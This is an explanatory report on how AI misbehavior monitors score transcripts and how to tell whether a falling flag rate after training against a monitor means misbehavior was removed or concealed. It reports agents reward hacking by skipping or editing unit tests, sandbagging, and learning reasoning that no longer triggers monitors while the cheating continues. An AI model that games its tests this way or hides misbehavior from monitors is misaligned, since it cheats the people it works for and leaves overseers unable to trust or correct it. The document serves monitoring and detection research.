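# Signs of Concealment in the Scores of AI Misbehavior Monitors

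## Monitor scores, and the two explanations for a falling flag rate

A misbehavior monitor is a program that reads a record of what an AI system did and gives it a suspicion score. The score is a number for how much the record looks like misbehavior, such as cheating on a test, sabotage, or deliberately poor work. If the score is high enough, the monitor flags the record for closer inspection. AI developers use monitors because AI systems now write more code and take more steps than people can check by hand.

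Some developers and researchers also use the score in training, so that the model gets less reward when its behavior looks suspicious. The monitor then usually flags fewer records, either because the model misbehaves less or because it misbehaves in ways the monitor now misses. The number of flags can't show which explanation is correct, but certain changes in the finer pattern of the scores may be signs that the model is still misbehaving.

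### From a transcript to a flag

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives the example of an agent, a language model that can open and edit files, that was instructed to make all the unit tests pass in a half-finished code repository. Unit tests are small programs that check whether code does what it should. The agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote out before acting, included the observation that a short function in the test configuration would make the testing program skip every test. The agent then added that function, so no tests ran and none failed, but the missing code was still unwritten. This is reward hacking, which means collecting the reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task measures success.

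The transcript consists of the task, the reasoning and the edits. A monitor can be a second language model that receives the transcript with instructions on what to look for. OpenAI's monitor had to decide whether a "student" had edited the tests, skipped them or hardcoded the expected answers, and then give a verdict of hacked or not hacked. Other monitors return a numerical score. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a monitor that returns a value between 0 and 1. Suppose such a monitor gives the test-skipping transcript a score of 0.97.

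The score means little without a threshold. METR ran its monitor on innocent runs, in which the agent had only its ordinary task to do, and set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 5% of them. If the threshold is 0.56, the monitor flags a transcript that scores 0.97. The flag rate is the share of all transcripts that the monitor flags.

A reasoning monitor reads the agent's chain of thought, and sometimes its actions too. An action monitor reads only the agent's commands, file edits and final output. A probe uses the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes text, rather than the text itself. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights beforehand from labeled examples, so that misbehavior gives a high sum.

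What a monitor reads can greatly affect how much misbehavior it catches. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, the March 2025 paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues behind OpenAI's post, describes a frontier model during training as two hacks spread to nearly all of its tasks. The researchers could find both hacks afterwards with a simple text search, which gave them a list of true cases. OpenAI's model GPT-4o caught 60% of these cases when it read only the actions and 95% when it also read the reasoning.

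### Measuring a monitor

Five measures recur in work on monitors. Take a batch of 1,000 transcripts in which 100 contain misbehavior.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | the true share of transcripts that contain the misbehavior | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Recall | the share of misbehaving transcripts that the monitor flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | the share of clean transcripts that the monitor flags | 45 of 900, or 5% |
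| AUROC | the chance that a random misbehaving transcript outscores a random clean one | 0.96: it does so in 96 of 100 random pairs |
| d′ ("d-prime") | the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations | averages of 0.70 and 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.16 give d′ = 2.5 |

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. AUROC and d′ measure how well the scores separate the two groups, regardless of threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

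The figures in the table are consistent with each other if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. In that case AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and recall at a 5% false-positive rate is Φ(d′ − 1.645). With d′ = 2.5 these come to 0.96 and 80%. Real scores seldom follow such curves exactly, but these values are realistic. In METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), the best prompted monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and at a 5% false-positive rate they caught roughly 80 to 90% of the bad runs. But in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 conference paper, a sandbagging probe's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.51, about chance level, on models that sandbagged without putting it into words.

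The flag rate mixes three of these quantities:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

In the batch, the monitor flags 80 bad transcripts and 45 clean ones, so the flag rate is 12.5%. If there were no misbehavior, the monitor would still flag 5% of transcripts.

### How a score enters training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the higher-reward attempts more likely. A developer who wants to train against a monitor subtracts a penalty from the reward, usually in one of two ways.

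The first is a penalty that grows with the score. If s is the suspicion score and λ a constant that sets the strength, the reward becomes

reward = task reward − λs

The second is a fixed penalty c, which the model receives only when s reaches the threshold.

The two penalties reward different changes. Suppose the threshold is 0.56 and λ and c both equal 1. Lowering a transcript's score from 0.90 to 0.60 gains 0.30 under the growing penalty but nothing under the fixed one, since the monitor flags the transcript either way. Lowering it from 0.58 to 0.54 gains only 0.04 under the growing penalty but the full 1 under the fixed one. Below the threshold, only the growing penalty rewards lowering the score further, down to zero.

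Noise slightly weakens the contrast, because a language model used as a monitor may return different verdicts on the same transcript. If it flags a transcript in 70% of readings, the average penalty is 0.7c, and a rewording that lowers that share to 40% reduces the average penalty by 0.3c. With a noisy monitor, the average penalty therefore slopes somewhat near the cutoff, even though the penalty for each flag is fixed.

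A monitor whose scores affect training in any of these ways is a trained-against monitor. The developer keeps a held-out monitor's scores out of training and uses them only to check the result. The distinction is not always clear. In its frontier runs, OpenAI used flags to choose which faulty tasks to repair. Baker and colleagues point out that this too exerts slight pressure, because the repairs remove the hacks the monitor catches and leave training to reinforce the ones it misses. They had found no evidence of such an effect.

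### Removal and concealment

The flag rate in the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts might fall from 12.5% to 6.5% after training against the monitor.

One possibility is removal, in which the flag rate falls because misbehavior has become less prevalent. If only 20 transcripts now contain misbehavior and recall is still 80%, the monitor flags 16 of them. It also flags 5% of the 980 clean transcripts, or 49, for a total of 65 flags.

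Or all 100 misbehaving transcripts are still there and recall has dropped to 20%. The monitor flags 20 of them, and with the same 45 false alarms as before that again makes 65. This is concealment: the flag rate falls because recall falls while the misbehavior continues. In the first case the monitor misses 4 bad transcripts and in the second it misses 80, yet the flag rate is identical. (The false-positive rate can move too, if the model comes to write in a way that sets off fewer false alarms. That is neither removal nor concealment, but it also lowers the count.)

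"Concealment," as defined here, does not imply a plan. Two attempts at a task may cheat in exactly the same way, while the reasoning mentions the cheat in only one of them. A reasoning monitor flags only that attempt, so the other gets a higher reward, and training makes attempts like it more probable. Over thousands of updates, silent cheating replaces open cheating. This can happen even if the model has no information that a monitor exists, because training favors attempts with low monitor scores, and these include both honest work and unnoticed cheating.

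Which explanation applies depends on what the model can already do and how difficult honest work and hidden cheating are. The penalty can push the model toward honest solutions if they are within reach, but if the task is too hard or cheating is much easier, unnoticed cheating may be the easiest way to earn reward. Both can also happen together, as OpenAI found.

### OpenAI's experiment of March 2025

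For this experiment, Baker and colleagues used a smaller agent than the frontier model, in the same kind of coding task. Each task had a small codebase with some failing unit tests, and the agent earned its reward by making all of them pass. The researchers deliberately made it possible for the agent to edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. The count misses other kinds of cheating, such as hardcoded answers, so it is a lower bound.

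The monitor was GPT-4o, which here gave its two-way verdict after reading only the chain of thought. The researchers first did a control run with no penalty. Cheating rose steadily, and the agent was open about it in its reasoning. By halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case.

Baker and colleagues then changed the reward so that the agent had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor, and triggering it wiped out the whole reward. The resulting agent produced more honest solutions than the control run and cheated less, so the penalty removed some of the cheating. But the agent still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall on that cheating fell to near zero. In a sample transcript, the reasoning reads like ordinary debugging, and then the agent replaces a test's check with a line that does nothing. Baker and colleagues say that hacks this simple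 could escape only because the monitor did not see the agent's actions.

Early in training the penalty helped, producing more genuine solutions and no more cheating than in the control run. The researchers also used the monitor as a filter, drawing up to 32 solutions per task and keeping the first one it accepted. About a quarter of the way into training, cheating among the accepted solutions rose quickly for the penalized agent but stayed low for the control agent. The researchers could see this rise because they had a separate way to count cheating, and they note that without one, nobody could have told that the agent was misaligned.

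The measurements support only the claim that the agent kept cheating while its reasoning stopped triggering the monitor. OpenAI goes further and describes the agent as having learned to hide its intent, but the narrower claim is enough to interpret the scores.

### The same effect on open models

Baker and colleagues plot their penalized agent's cheating rates but do not give the numbers, and their experiment ran on OpenAI's internal systems. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on openly available models of about seven billion parameters. A monitor read the task and the model's reasoning and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model was hacking. The model got a higher reward when the verdict was "not hacking." The three kinds of task each had a planted loophole. In short Python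 problems, the model could write code for only the visible tests. In hard math problems, any negative number was marked correct. When the task was to translate mathematical statements into the formal language Lean 4, an empty but valid statement passed.

| Task | Hacking, control run | Hacking, with monitor penalty | Monitor accuracy, control run | Monitor accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
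| Python problems | 95.7% | 72.0% | 92.5% | 28.5% |
| Mathematics | 99.1% | 96.9% | 31.9% | 6.4% |
| Lean 4 translation | 85.1% | 98.4% | 16.0% | 0.8% |

Accuracy here is the share of all verdicts, on both clean and hacked answers, that were right. In the Python row with the penalty, 28% of answers were not hacks and the monitor was right 28.5% of the time, about the same as if it had called every answer clean. So a quarter of the hacking had gone, and the monitor apparently no longer detected the rest. Hacking followed a path similar to OpenAI's. It fell for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then came back as the reasoning stopped revealing it. In the Lean 4 task, the penalized model ended up hacking more than the control.

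In the mathematics and Lean 4 tasks, the monitor did badly even in the control runs, where its verdict played no part in training. The reasoning looked genuine, but the final answer used the loophole anyway. Recall can evidently fall even when nothing is penalized, which is a good reason to include a control run and not to treat a fall as a sign of intent.

Anwar and colleagues also trained a model with the same monitor penalty plus a reward for reasoning from which the final answer is predictable. Hacking on the Python problems ended at 11.9% and monitor accuracy at 88.9%. The penalty had produced mostly concealment without this reward, and it produced mostly removal with it. However, the models were small, and the researchers had primed them to find the loopholes, with example hacks for the Python problems and hints in the instructions for the mathematics. The rates are therefore weak evidence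 of how often such behavior occurs in ordinary training.

A second 2026 paper, *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, reproduces the effect in open models on Python problems and on a task called Largest Island. In Largest Island, only hacking earns the reward, so training has no honest alternative to reinforce. Probes on the models' activations kept a high recall, unlike the reasoning monitor.

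OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors.

### Four patterns in the scores

All of these experiments had a planted loophole and a separate way to count how often it was used. A developer who trains a model on thousands of varied tasks usually has neither and has to rely on the scores. Four patterns in the scores can be taken as signs of concealment. Scores may cluster just below the threshold, as if transcripts had changed just enough to avoid a flag. Detectors that used to agree may increasingly disagree, typically because the monitor used in training stops flagging transcripts while a held-out one continues. Near misses, the transcripts that score in a fixed band just below the threshold, may become rarer, because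 misbehavior that the monitor no longer detects scores below that band too. The cases that the monitor still flags may also become subtler, since a penalty eliminates the blatant ones first.

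## What removal and concealment predict about the scores

A monitor scores every transcript, including the thousands it does not flag, so a developer can plot all the scores as a histogram and study its shape. The usefulness of the histogram depends on how removal and concealment each change it.

### Scores as a mixture of two groups

Let f(s) be the share of all transcripts that receive the score s. Every transcript either contains misbehavior or is clean, so f is a weighted sum of two distributions:

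f(s) = (1 − p)·f0(s) + p·f1(s)

Here p is the prevalence, f0 is the distribution of scores among clean transcripts, and f1 is the distribution among misbehaving ones. Recall is the fraction of f1 at or above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of f0 at or above it. Summing the equation over all scores at or above the threshold gives the earlier formula for the flag rate.

Statisticians use the same equation wherever two populations are mixed together without labels. Geneticists, for example, test thousands of genes at once, most of which have no connection to the disease under study. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) discusses the equation in that setting and calls it the two-groups model.

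Removal lowers p and leaves f0 and f1 unchanged. Concealment shifts f1 toward lower scores without changing p, so less of f1 lies above the threshold.

Removal and concealment both have names in research on dataset shift, which is a difference between new data and the data used to develop a classifier. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses "prior probability shift" for a change in how common a disease is when patients who have it look the same as before. Removal corresponds to this shift. For conditions that cause their own symptoms, the survey uses "concept shift" when the disease stays as common but looks different. Concealment is a concept shift in the misbehaving group.

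### Two causes, one histogram

Suppose an AI system produces 100,000 transcripts, of which 2% contain misbehavior. The monitor's recall is 90% and its false-positive rate 0.5%, so it flags 2,290 transcripts. The developer then trains the system against the monitor. In a new batch of 100,000 transcripts, the monitor flags only 679. As in the earlier batch of 1,000, removal and concealment can both produce that number:

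| | Before training | After removal | After concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving transcripts | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 9.45% |
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 180 | 189 |
| False alarms | 490 | 499 | 490 |
| All flags | 2,290 | 679 | 679 |
| Misbehaving transcripts below the threshold | 200 | 20 | 1,811 |

Reading the flagged transcripts barely helps distinguish removal from concealment. Reviewers who read all 679 would find about 180 real cases after removal and about 189 after concealment, a difference smaller than the chance variation of about 13 in either direction. Only about 27% of the flags would be correct, down from 79%. Removal would also cause this drop, even with a working monitor, because it reduces the number of real cases but leaves the false alarms.

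The important difference between removal and concealment is in the 99,321 transcripts that the monitor did not flag. About one in 5,000 of these contains misbehavior after removal, compared with one in 55 after concealment.

The histogram need not show this difference. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 misbehaving transcripts still score as they did before and the other 1,800 now score exactly as clean transcripts do. The monitor flags 90% of the 200 (180 transcripts) and 0.5% of the 1,800 (9 transcripts), for a total of 189 out of 2,000, which gives the recall of 9.45%. Because the 1,800 have the same distribution of scores as clean transcripts, the histogram after concealment matches the histogram after removal at every score, apart from chance variation.

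Concealment can also produce a detectable excess of scores just below the threshold. Suppose instead that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width and that training lowers the scores of all 2,000 misbehaving transcripts by the same amount. d′ is 3.86 before training and has to fall to 1.26 for recall to fall to 9.45%. This adds misbehaving transcripts to the clean ones that score just below the threshold. The developer would count about 2,010 transcripts between 2 standard deviations above the clean average and the threshold at 2.58, compared with about 1,785 after removal. A developer who knew f0 very precisely could notice the excess, but a 13% rise in the number of clean transcripts in that range would produce the same count.

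### Changes in the clean transcripts and in the monitor

Such a rise is quite possible, because f0 can change too. For example, the system may get new kinds of tasks, or training may alter its style.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured how far clean scores can move. A hijacked agent is one that follows instructions an attacker has planted in its input. One of the paper's detectors used the names of the agent's tools and general features of its behavior. When the researchers masked the tool names, as if every tool were new to the detector, its false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7% at the same threshold.

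The flag rate also depends on the mix of clean sessions. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary clean sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives," clean sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, it would flag about 203 of every 1,000 sessions, and only about 15 of those flags would be correct. Without the hard negatives, it would flag about 131 per 1,000, a drop of about a third, even though the attacks and the recall had not changed.

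How much this matters depends on how many flags are false alarms. In the example of 100,000 transcripts, a drop in f0 could remove at most the 490 false alarms, leaving 1,800 flags, so it could not explain a fall to 679. A rise in f0 could still hide concealment if new false alarms replaced the lost correct flags and kept the flag rate steady.

The monitor may also change. Many monitors are language models that an outside company runs, and the company can replace the model without changing its name. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models score the same set of machine learning research proposals. The newer version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals in the main test set the same score. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, so someone who read only the rationales would have seen nothing wrong.

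*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to detect such a change. The developer keeps a fixed set of human-labeled items and regularly has the current judge rescore them. If the scores move, the judge must have changed. In Li's tests, this method correctly attributed a silent version change to the judge in all 60 runs. A common alternative, which repeats a simple significance test on a rolling window, raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

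However, fixed items cannot reveal concealment. A frozen monitor gives old transcripts the same scores as before, even if it now misses most of the misbehavior in new ones. The method rules out a change in the monitor but not the other three causes.

### Evasion and degradation

Evasion and degradation are easy to confuse. Evasion means misbehaving transcripts get lower suspicion scores than before, so f1 moves down. Degradation means the monitor gets worse at telling misbehaving transcripts from clean ones, so f0 and f1 overlap more. When f1 moves down toward an unchanged f0, both happen. In the bell-curve version of the example, the average misbehaving score drops by 2.6 standard deviations, and AUROC falls from 0.997 to 0.81.

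Evasion can also happen without degradation. Suppose training makes all of the system's writing look more innocent, so that the scores of clean and misbehaving transcripts both drop by 2.6 standard deviations. At the old threshold, recall again falls from 90% to 9.45%, and false alarms almost vanish, which is a visible clue. But the two groups are as far apart as before, so a developer can restore the old recall at the old false-positive rate by lowering the threshold by 2.6 standard deviations.

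A monitor can also degrade without evasion. If clean transcripts start to look more suspicious, f0 rises toward f1 and the monitor separates the groups less well, though it still flags 90% of the misbehavior. This raises the flag rate, so it cannot explain why a developer sees fewer flags.

Zhang and Yang make a similar distinction for judges that change while the scored items stay the same. A judge whose "origin" has moved scores everything higher or lower but keeps the order, and recalibration fixes this. A judge that has lost "resolution" no longer distinguishes between items, and they advise withholding it. The newer Qwen judge's change was mostly a shift in origin. It scored proposals about 0.3 standard deviations more leniently, while its separation of clean from flawed proposals improved from 1.88 to 3.17 standard deviations. For Mistral-Small, separation dropped from 0.73 to 0.24.

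Recall at a fixed threshold could fall because the scores shifted, which recalibration can fix, or because the monitor became worse at telling misbehavior from other behavior, which no choice of threshold can fix. Both count as concealment if the misbehavior continues, because the definition concerns only what the monitor flags.

### Why one monitor's scores cannot identify the cause

The matching histograms in the example are an instance of a general result, which holds even if the monitor never changes and the developer knows f0 exactly. The argument goes as follows:

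1. The developer observes f, the distribution of all the scores, but does not know which transcripts contain misbehavior.
2. f is a mixture of f0 and f1 in the proportions 1 − p and p.
3. The developer knows f0, perhaps from tasks that offer no opportunity to misbehave, but knows neither p nor f1.
4. Take any p and f1 that fit the observed scores. Now raise the prevalence by some amount γ, and suppose that the additional misbehaving transcripts score just as clean ones do. The misbehaving distribution becomes (p·f1 + γ·f0)/(p + γ), and the mixture is again exactly f.
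5. So every prevalence from p up to 100% fits the scores equally well, and no statistic that the developer computes from the scores can separate them.

Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, give the rewriting in step 4 and work out what the data can establish, which is a minimum. In the notation used here, when the scores vary continuously,

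smallest possible prevalence = p × (1 − the lowest value of f1/f0)

If some scores are common among clean transcripts but very rare among misbehaving ones, the lowest value of f1/f0 is close to zero, and the smallest possible prevalence is close to the true prevalence. In the concealment case of the example, nine tenths of the misbehaving transcripts score like clean ones, so f1/f0 never falls below 0.9. The true prevalence is 2%, so the smallest possible prevalence is 2% × 0.1 = 0.2%, the same as the prevalence after removal. More transcripts would make the estimate of this minimum more precise but would not bring the minimum closer to 2%.

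The usual remedy is to assume irreducibility, the condition that the unknown distribution contains no portion of the known one. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) derives the same ambiguity and gives irreducibility as the standard condition. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) notes that under this condition the true proportion equals the one that can be computed from the data. For a monitor, irreducibility means that no share of the misbehaving transcripts scores the way clean ones do. Bradley Efron's "zero assumption" in genetics is similar. *Comment* (2008), a published reply to the two-groups paper, describes it as expecting no discoveries near the center of f0, the null distribution.

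Such assumptions are often reasonable for genes, which do not change in response to the statistical test. But a monitor's penalty favors misbehaving transcripts that score like clean ones, so the assumption is least safe where the developer most needs it.

Assuming f1 has not changed also settles the matter, but only by presupposing removal. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) examines methods that use a classifier's scores to estimate how common something is, such as toxic comments on social media. Each method assumes that some property stays the same between the old data and the new, and different assumptions give different estimates from the same scores. One common assumption is that the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. Under that assumption, the 679 flags imply a prevalence of 0.2% in both cases of the example, which is right after removal but wrong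 by a factor of ten after concealment.

In the simulations of *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), every estimation method did worse as concept shift grew. The paper describes this as unsurprising, because none of the methods was designed for arbitrary changes in how a class looks. Wu and Resnick find that a more accurate classifier makes the estimate less sensitive to a wrong assumption, but this helps less when training has lowered the classifier's accuracy.

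Besides the histogram, a developer usually knows what kind of penalty was used, for how long, and what the scores looked like before. This knowledge can still help, but the developer has to use it to make an assumption about f1, since the scores cannot provide one.

### What each pattern assumes

Each of the four patterns relies on an assumption of this kind. Clustering just below the threshold is a sign of concealment if the scores of misbehaving transcripts tend to drop only far enough to avoid a flag, so that f1 is concentrated there and f0 is not. This is plausible when the penalty is fixed.

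Concealment would reduce near misses only under nearly the opposite assumption, that transcripts which escape the monitor score well below the near-miss band. Removal can reduce near misses too. If it thins out all of f1 evenly, near misses that come from misbehavior should decline at the same rate as correct flags, and only a steeper decline would be suspicious. The same transcripts cannot both accumulate in the band and skip it, so a developer who counts either an increase or a decrease in near misses as a sign of concealment needs a reason to expect one rather than the other.

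Growing disagreement between detectors relies on a second monitor with its own f1, which is assumed to stay high while the trained-against monitor's f1 falls.

If flagged cases become subtler, we can infer concealment only by assuming that removal would eliminate blatant and subtle cases at the same rate. Removal would then leave the shape of f1 above the threshold unchanged, so a change in that shape would mean that f1 had moved. This assumption doesn't follow from the mixture equation and has to be supported by evidence about how models respond to penalties.

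### Near-zero scores in nine training runs

An experiment with small models shows that very different behavior can produce similar scores. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to solve short Python problems. The model could see one test for each problem, and its reward depended on passing that test. The main shortcut was to write code that just returned the visible test's expected answer. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test.

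Zhou and Tao trained against three monitors. One was a probe on the model's activations. The other two measured how early the model reached its answer. These monitors cut the reasoning off partway, had a frozen copy of the model answer from what remained, and checked how often that answer matched the final one. One cut the reasoning at five points and the other at only one. An early match was suspicious because the model could take the shortcut before doing any real work. Before training, the three monitors separated hacks from honest solutions moderately well, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.78. A fourth monitor, a language model that read the whole transcript, did no better than guessing, and Zhou and Tao did not train against it.

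Each of the three monitors had three training runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

| Monitor in training | Median suspicion score | Hacking share in each run at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 1.00 on the five-cut monitor | 98.4% |
| Five cuts | 0.00 at the end of all three runs | 15.6%, 93.8%, 88.3% |
| One cut | 0.00 at the end of all three runs | 93.0%, 13.3%, 9.4% |
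| Probe | at its floor throughout training | 95.3%, 96.9%, 96.1% |

The two monitors that cut the reasoning had a median score of zero in all six runs, although the share of attempts that involved hacking ranged from 9% to 94%. Their average scores didn't rise with hacking either. With five cuts, the average stayed between 0.014 and 0.019 whether the model hacked in 16% of its attempts or in 94%. With one cut, the run with the most hacking had the lowest average, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 in the others. Scores were low in the runs with heavy hacking because training had changed the feature of the reasoning that these monitors measured, while the code still used a shortcut.

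The probe failed in a different way. Zhou and Tao had validated it at the end of the model's code, but during training the software read it at a later position, after fixed text that the software had added to every attempt. There the probe gave a score of about one billionth from the first recorded step onward. In the mixture, f0 and f1 were both zero before training could change them. The model had nothing to evade, and Zhou and Tao describe these runs as close to training without a monitor. The runs are evidence that a broken monitor can falsely reassure a developer, but they are not evidence about concealment.

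The three runs with little hacking are not clear cases of removal either. The model still hacked in 9% to 16% of its attempts. It failed even the visible test in 42% to 56%, usually because of a bug in what appeared to be a genuine attempt. Zhou and Tao do not claim that the penalty had brought the behavior under control. Heavy hacking had set in by step 58 in all four runs without a working monitor, and by the end, at step 120, in three of the six runs with one. If the monitors had made no difference, a split this favorable to them would still occur by chance one time in six.

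Three runs per monitor are also too few to show how often each outcome occurs. The penalty depended on how an attempt's score compared with those of other attempts at the same problem, so it set no absolute target, and Zhou and Tao acknowledge that this made a score near zero easy to reach. They did not keep the two cutting monitors' suspicion scores from training, so nobody can check whether the scores approached zero differently in the runs that ended with heavy hacking. The six runs do show that, within one setup, runs with similarly low scores can have very different shares of hacking, and that only the hidden tests distinguished them.

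### When misbehavior is defined by what the monitor sees

Hidden tests gave Zhou and Tao a measure of hacking that did not depend on any monitor. Without such a measure, removal and concealment can be indistinguishable. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) provide an example in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. They studied spillover, in which training against one monitor changes what a held-out monitor can detect. They penalized certain content only in a model's final output, then checked whether it also disappeared from the model's reasoning.

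They expected this for two reasons. First, a model that learns to write harmless-looking output may come to write everything that way. Second, because the output follows from the reasoning, harmless-looking reasoning makes harmless-looking output more likely, so training reinforces that reasoning.

In one task, the model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. The monitor was a simple text search that checked both the output and the reasoning for the fully expanded derivative, and the model was penalized when it appeared in the output. The model's instructions included examples that used the product rule, which never requires the expanded form, but the model did not use this method before training. After training, the model still earned a high reward, and the expanded derivative no longer appeared in its output or its reasoning.

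This looks like concealment because the score fell and the model still completed the task. A reader objected that the behavior consisted of writing out the expanded derivative, so if the text did not contain the derivative, the behavior had not occurred. The authors agreed and now treat the task as an example of a large change in how the model reasons, not of obfuscation.

The mixture model leads to the same conclusion. If misbehavior means that a certain string appears in the reasoning, a monitor that searches for the string has 100% recall by definition, so any drop in the flag rate must come from lower prevalence. If the behavior is instead defined as factoring the derivative at all, it did continue unseen, but factoring was what the training rewarded.

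Another of their tasks does show concealment. The researchers randomized the correct answers to a set of questions, and a hint in the prompt gave the correct answer. The model could be consistently right only by using the hint, so its answers showed that it had used the hint, whatever it wrote. After training that penalized mentioning the hint in the output, the model also mentioned the hint far less often in its reasoning, but still used it to answer.

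## Scores clustering just below the threshold

Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever a monitor gives one of its transcripts a suspicion score of 70 or more out of 100, and after training an unusual number of transcripts score between 60 and 69. Perhaps many of them would have scored in the 70s before training changed the model's behavior just enough to avoid the penalty. Economists use the term "bunching" when there are more observations just to one side of a cutoff than they would expect from the rest of the distribution. They have looked for it in tax returns, company accounts and public contracts, where people gain by being on the favorable side of a cutoff.

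Bunching just below the threshold suggests concealment if training rewarded the model for staying under that specific threshold, if the model's scores can shift finely enough to land just below it, and if nothing else puts scores there. The transcripts whose scores moved below the threshold must also contain misbehavior.

### When a penalty produces a cluster

Only a fixed penalty for scores above the cutoff creates an incentive to stop just below it. A penalty that grows with the score has no cutoff, so it keeps pushing scores toward the minimum. Zhou and Tao's penalty also had no cutoff and had the same effect. After training with penalties like these, the absence of a cluster just below the threshold is not evidence against concealment.

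With a fixed penalty, a cluster can form even if the model has no information about the cutoff. Suppose the scores of misbehaving transcripts follow a bell curve with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. About 16% of them fall below a cutoff of 70 and escape the penalty. If training eliminated the penalized misbehavior and made the misbehavior that escaped more common, 86% of what remained would score between 60 and 70, because the part of the curve below 70 is highest next to the cutoff. Real training changes behavior less neatly. If the average had instead been 50, nearly all the misbehavior would have escaped the penalty from the start, so training would have moved few scores below the cutoff.

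The cluster should appear just below the cutoff used during training. If that cutoff was 70 and the developer later raises it to 75 to reduce false alarms, the cluster should still appear just below 70.

### Noisy scores and second attempts

Noise in a monitor's scores can spread out a cluster just below the threshold, making it harder to see. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had language models rate each response ten times and found that at least one in five ratings differed from the model's most frequent rating of that response. Turning off the randomness in a model's output does not fully solve this. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) notes that even then its monitor may give widely different scores to the same evidence.

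Suppose a monitor flags scores of 70 or higher, and repeated readings of one transcript vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. A transcript that averages 69 is then flagged in about 42% of readings. The average has to fall to about 62 to bring the chance of a flag down to 5%. At that average, about 59% of readings land in the 60s and 36% land lower, so the histogram has a broad hump centered around 62 and no sharp edge at 70.

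A developer can reduce the noise by scoring each stored transcript several times and averaging the results. Five independent scores per transcript cut the standard deviation from 5 points to 2.2. The hump gets narrower but stays centered near 62, so searching only the last two or three points below the threshold would still miss most of it.

A cutoff can leave a trace even in noisy scores. Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, describe an exam that students may retake only if they fail. No student can aim for an exact score, but the retakes still thin out the failing scores, right up to the pass mark. The same can happen with a monitor if the software blocks flagged attempts, has the agent try again and stores only the last attempt. The number of stored scores then drops abruptly at 70, even if the model has not changed. However, the new attempts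 can score anywhere below 70, so retries alone do not explain a surplus concentrated in the 60s.

### Testing for a jump

The standard test for a sudden change at a cutoff comes from McCrary (2007), *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*. In his example, a doctor plans to give a heart drug to the patients in waiting room A and a placebo to those in waiting room B. If the patients find out, room A gets crowded. The test checks for similar crowding on one side of a cutoff.

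The procedure begins with a histogram with very narrow bins, none of which contains scores from both sides of the cutoff. On each side separately, a straight line is then fitted to the heights of the bins, with the most weight on those nearest the cutoff. Extending both lines to the cutoff gives two estimates of the height there, and the test compares their logarithms:

θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

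If the line for scores above the threshold meets it at 110 transcripts per point and the line for scores below meets it at 440, θ is ln(110/440), or −1.39. Without a jump, θ should be zero apart from chance variation. An estimate more than about two standard errors from zero counts as evidence of a jump.

McCrary applied the test to elections to the US House of Representatives and found no jump at 50%, since no party can fine-tune its share of the vote. He did find a strong jump in roll-call votes inside the House, where members can make deals beforehand and then see whether their colleagues kept them. He distinguishes complete control over a number, such as an employer's choice of how many workers to hire, from partial control, where chance also plays a part. Partial control typically leaves no jump, so the test would miss the broad hump around 62 that a noisy monitor produces.

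The histogram requires a choice of bin width. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity*, avoid this choice by using the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of observations at or below each value. Its slope at each value is the density there. They fit a curve to the cumulative distribution on each side of the cutoff, take the slope of each curve at the cutoff, and divide the difference by its standard error. The analyst still has to choose how far from the cutoff to look, although their software can choose this distance from the data.

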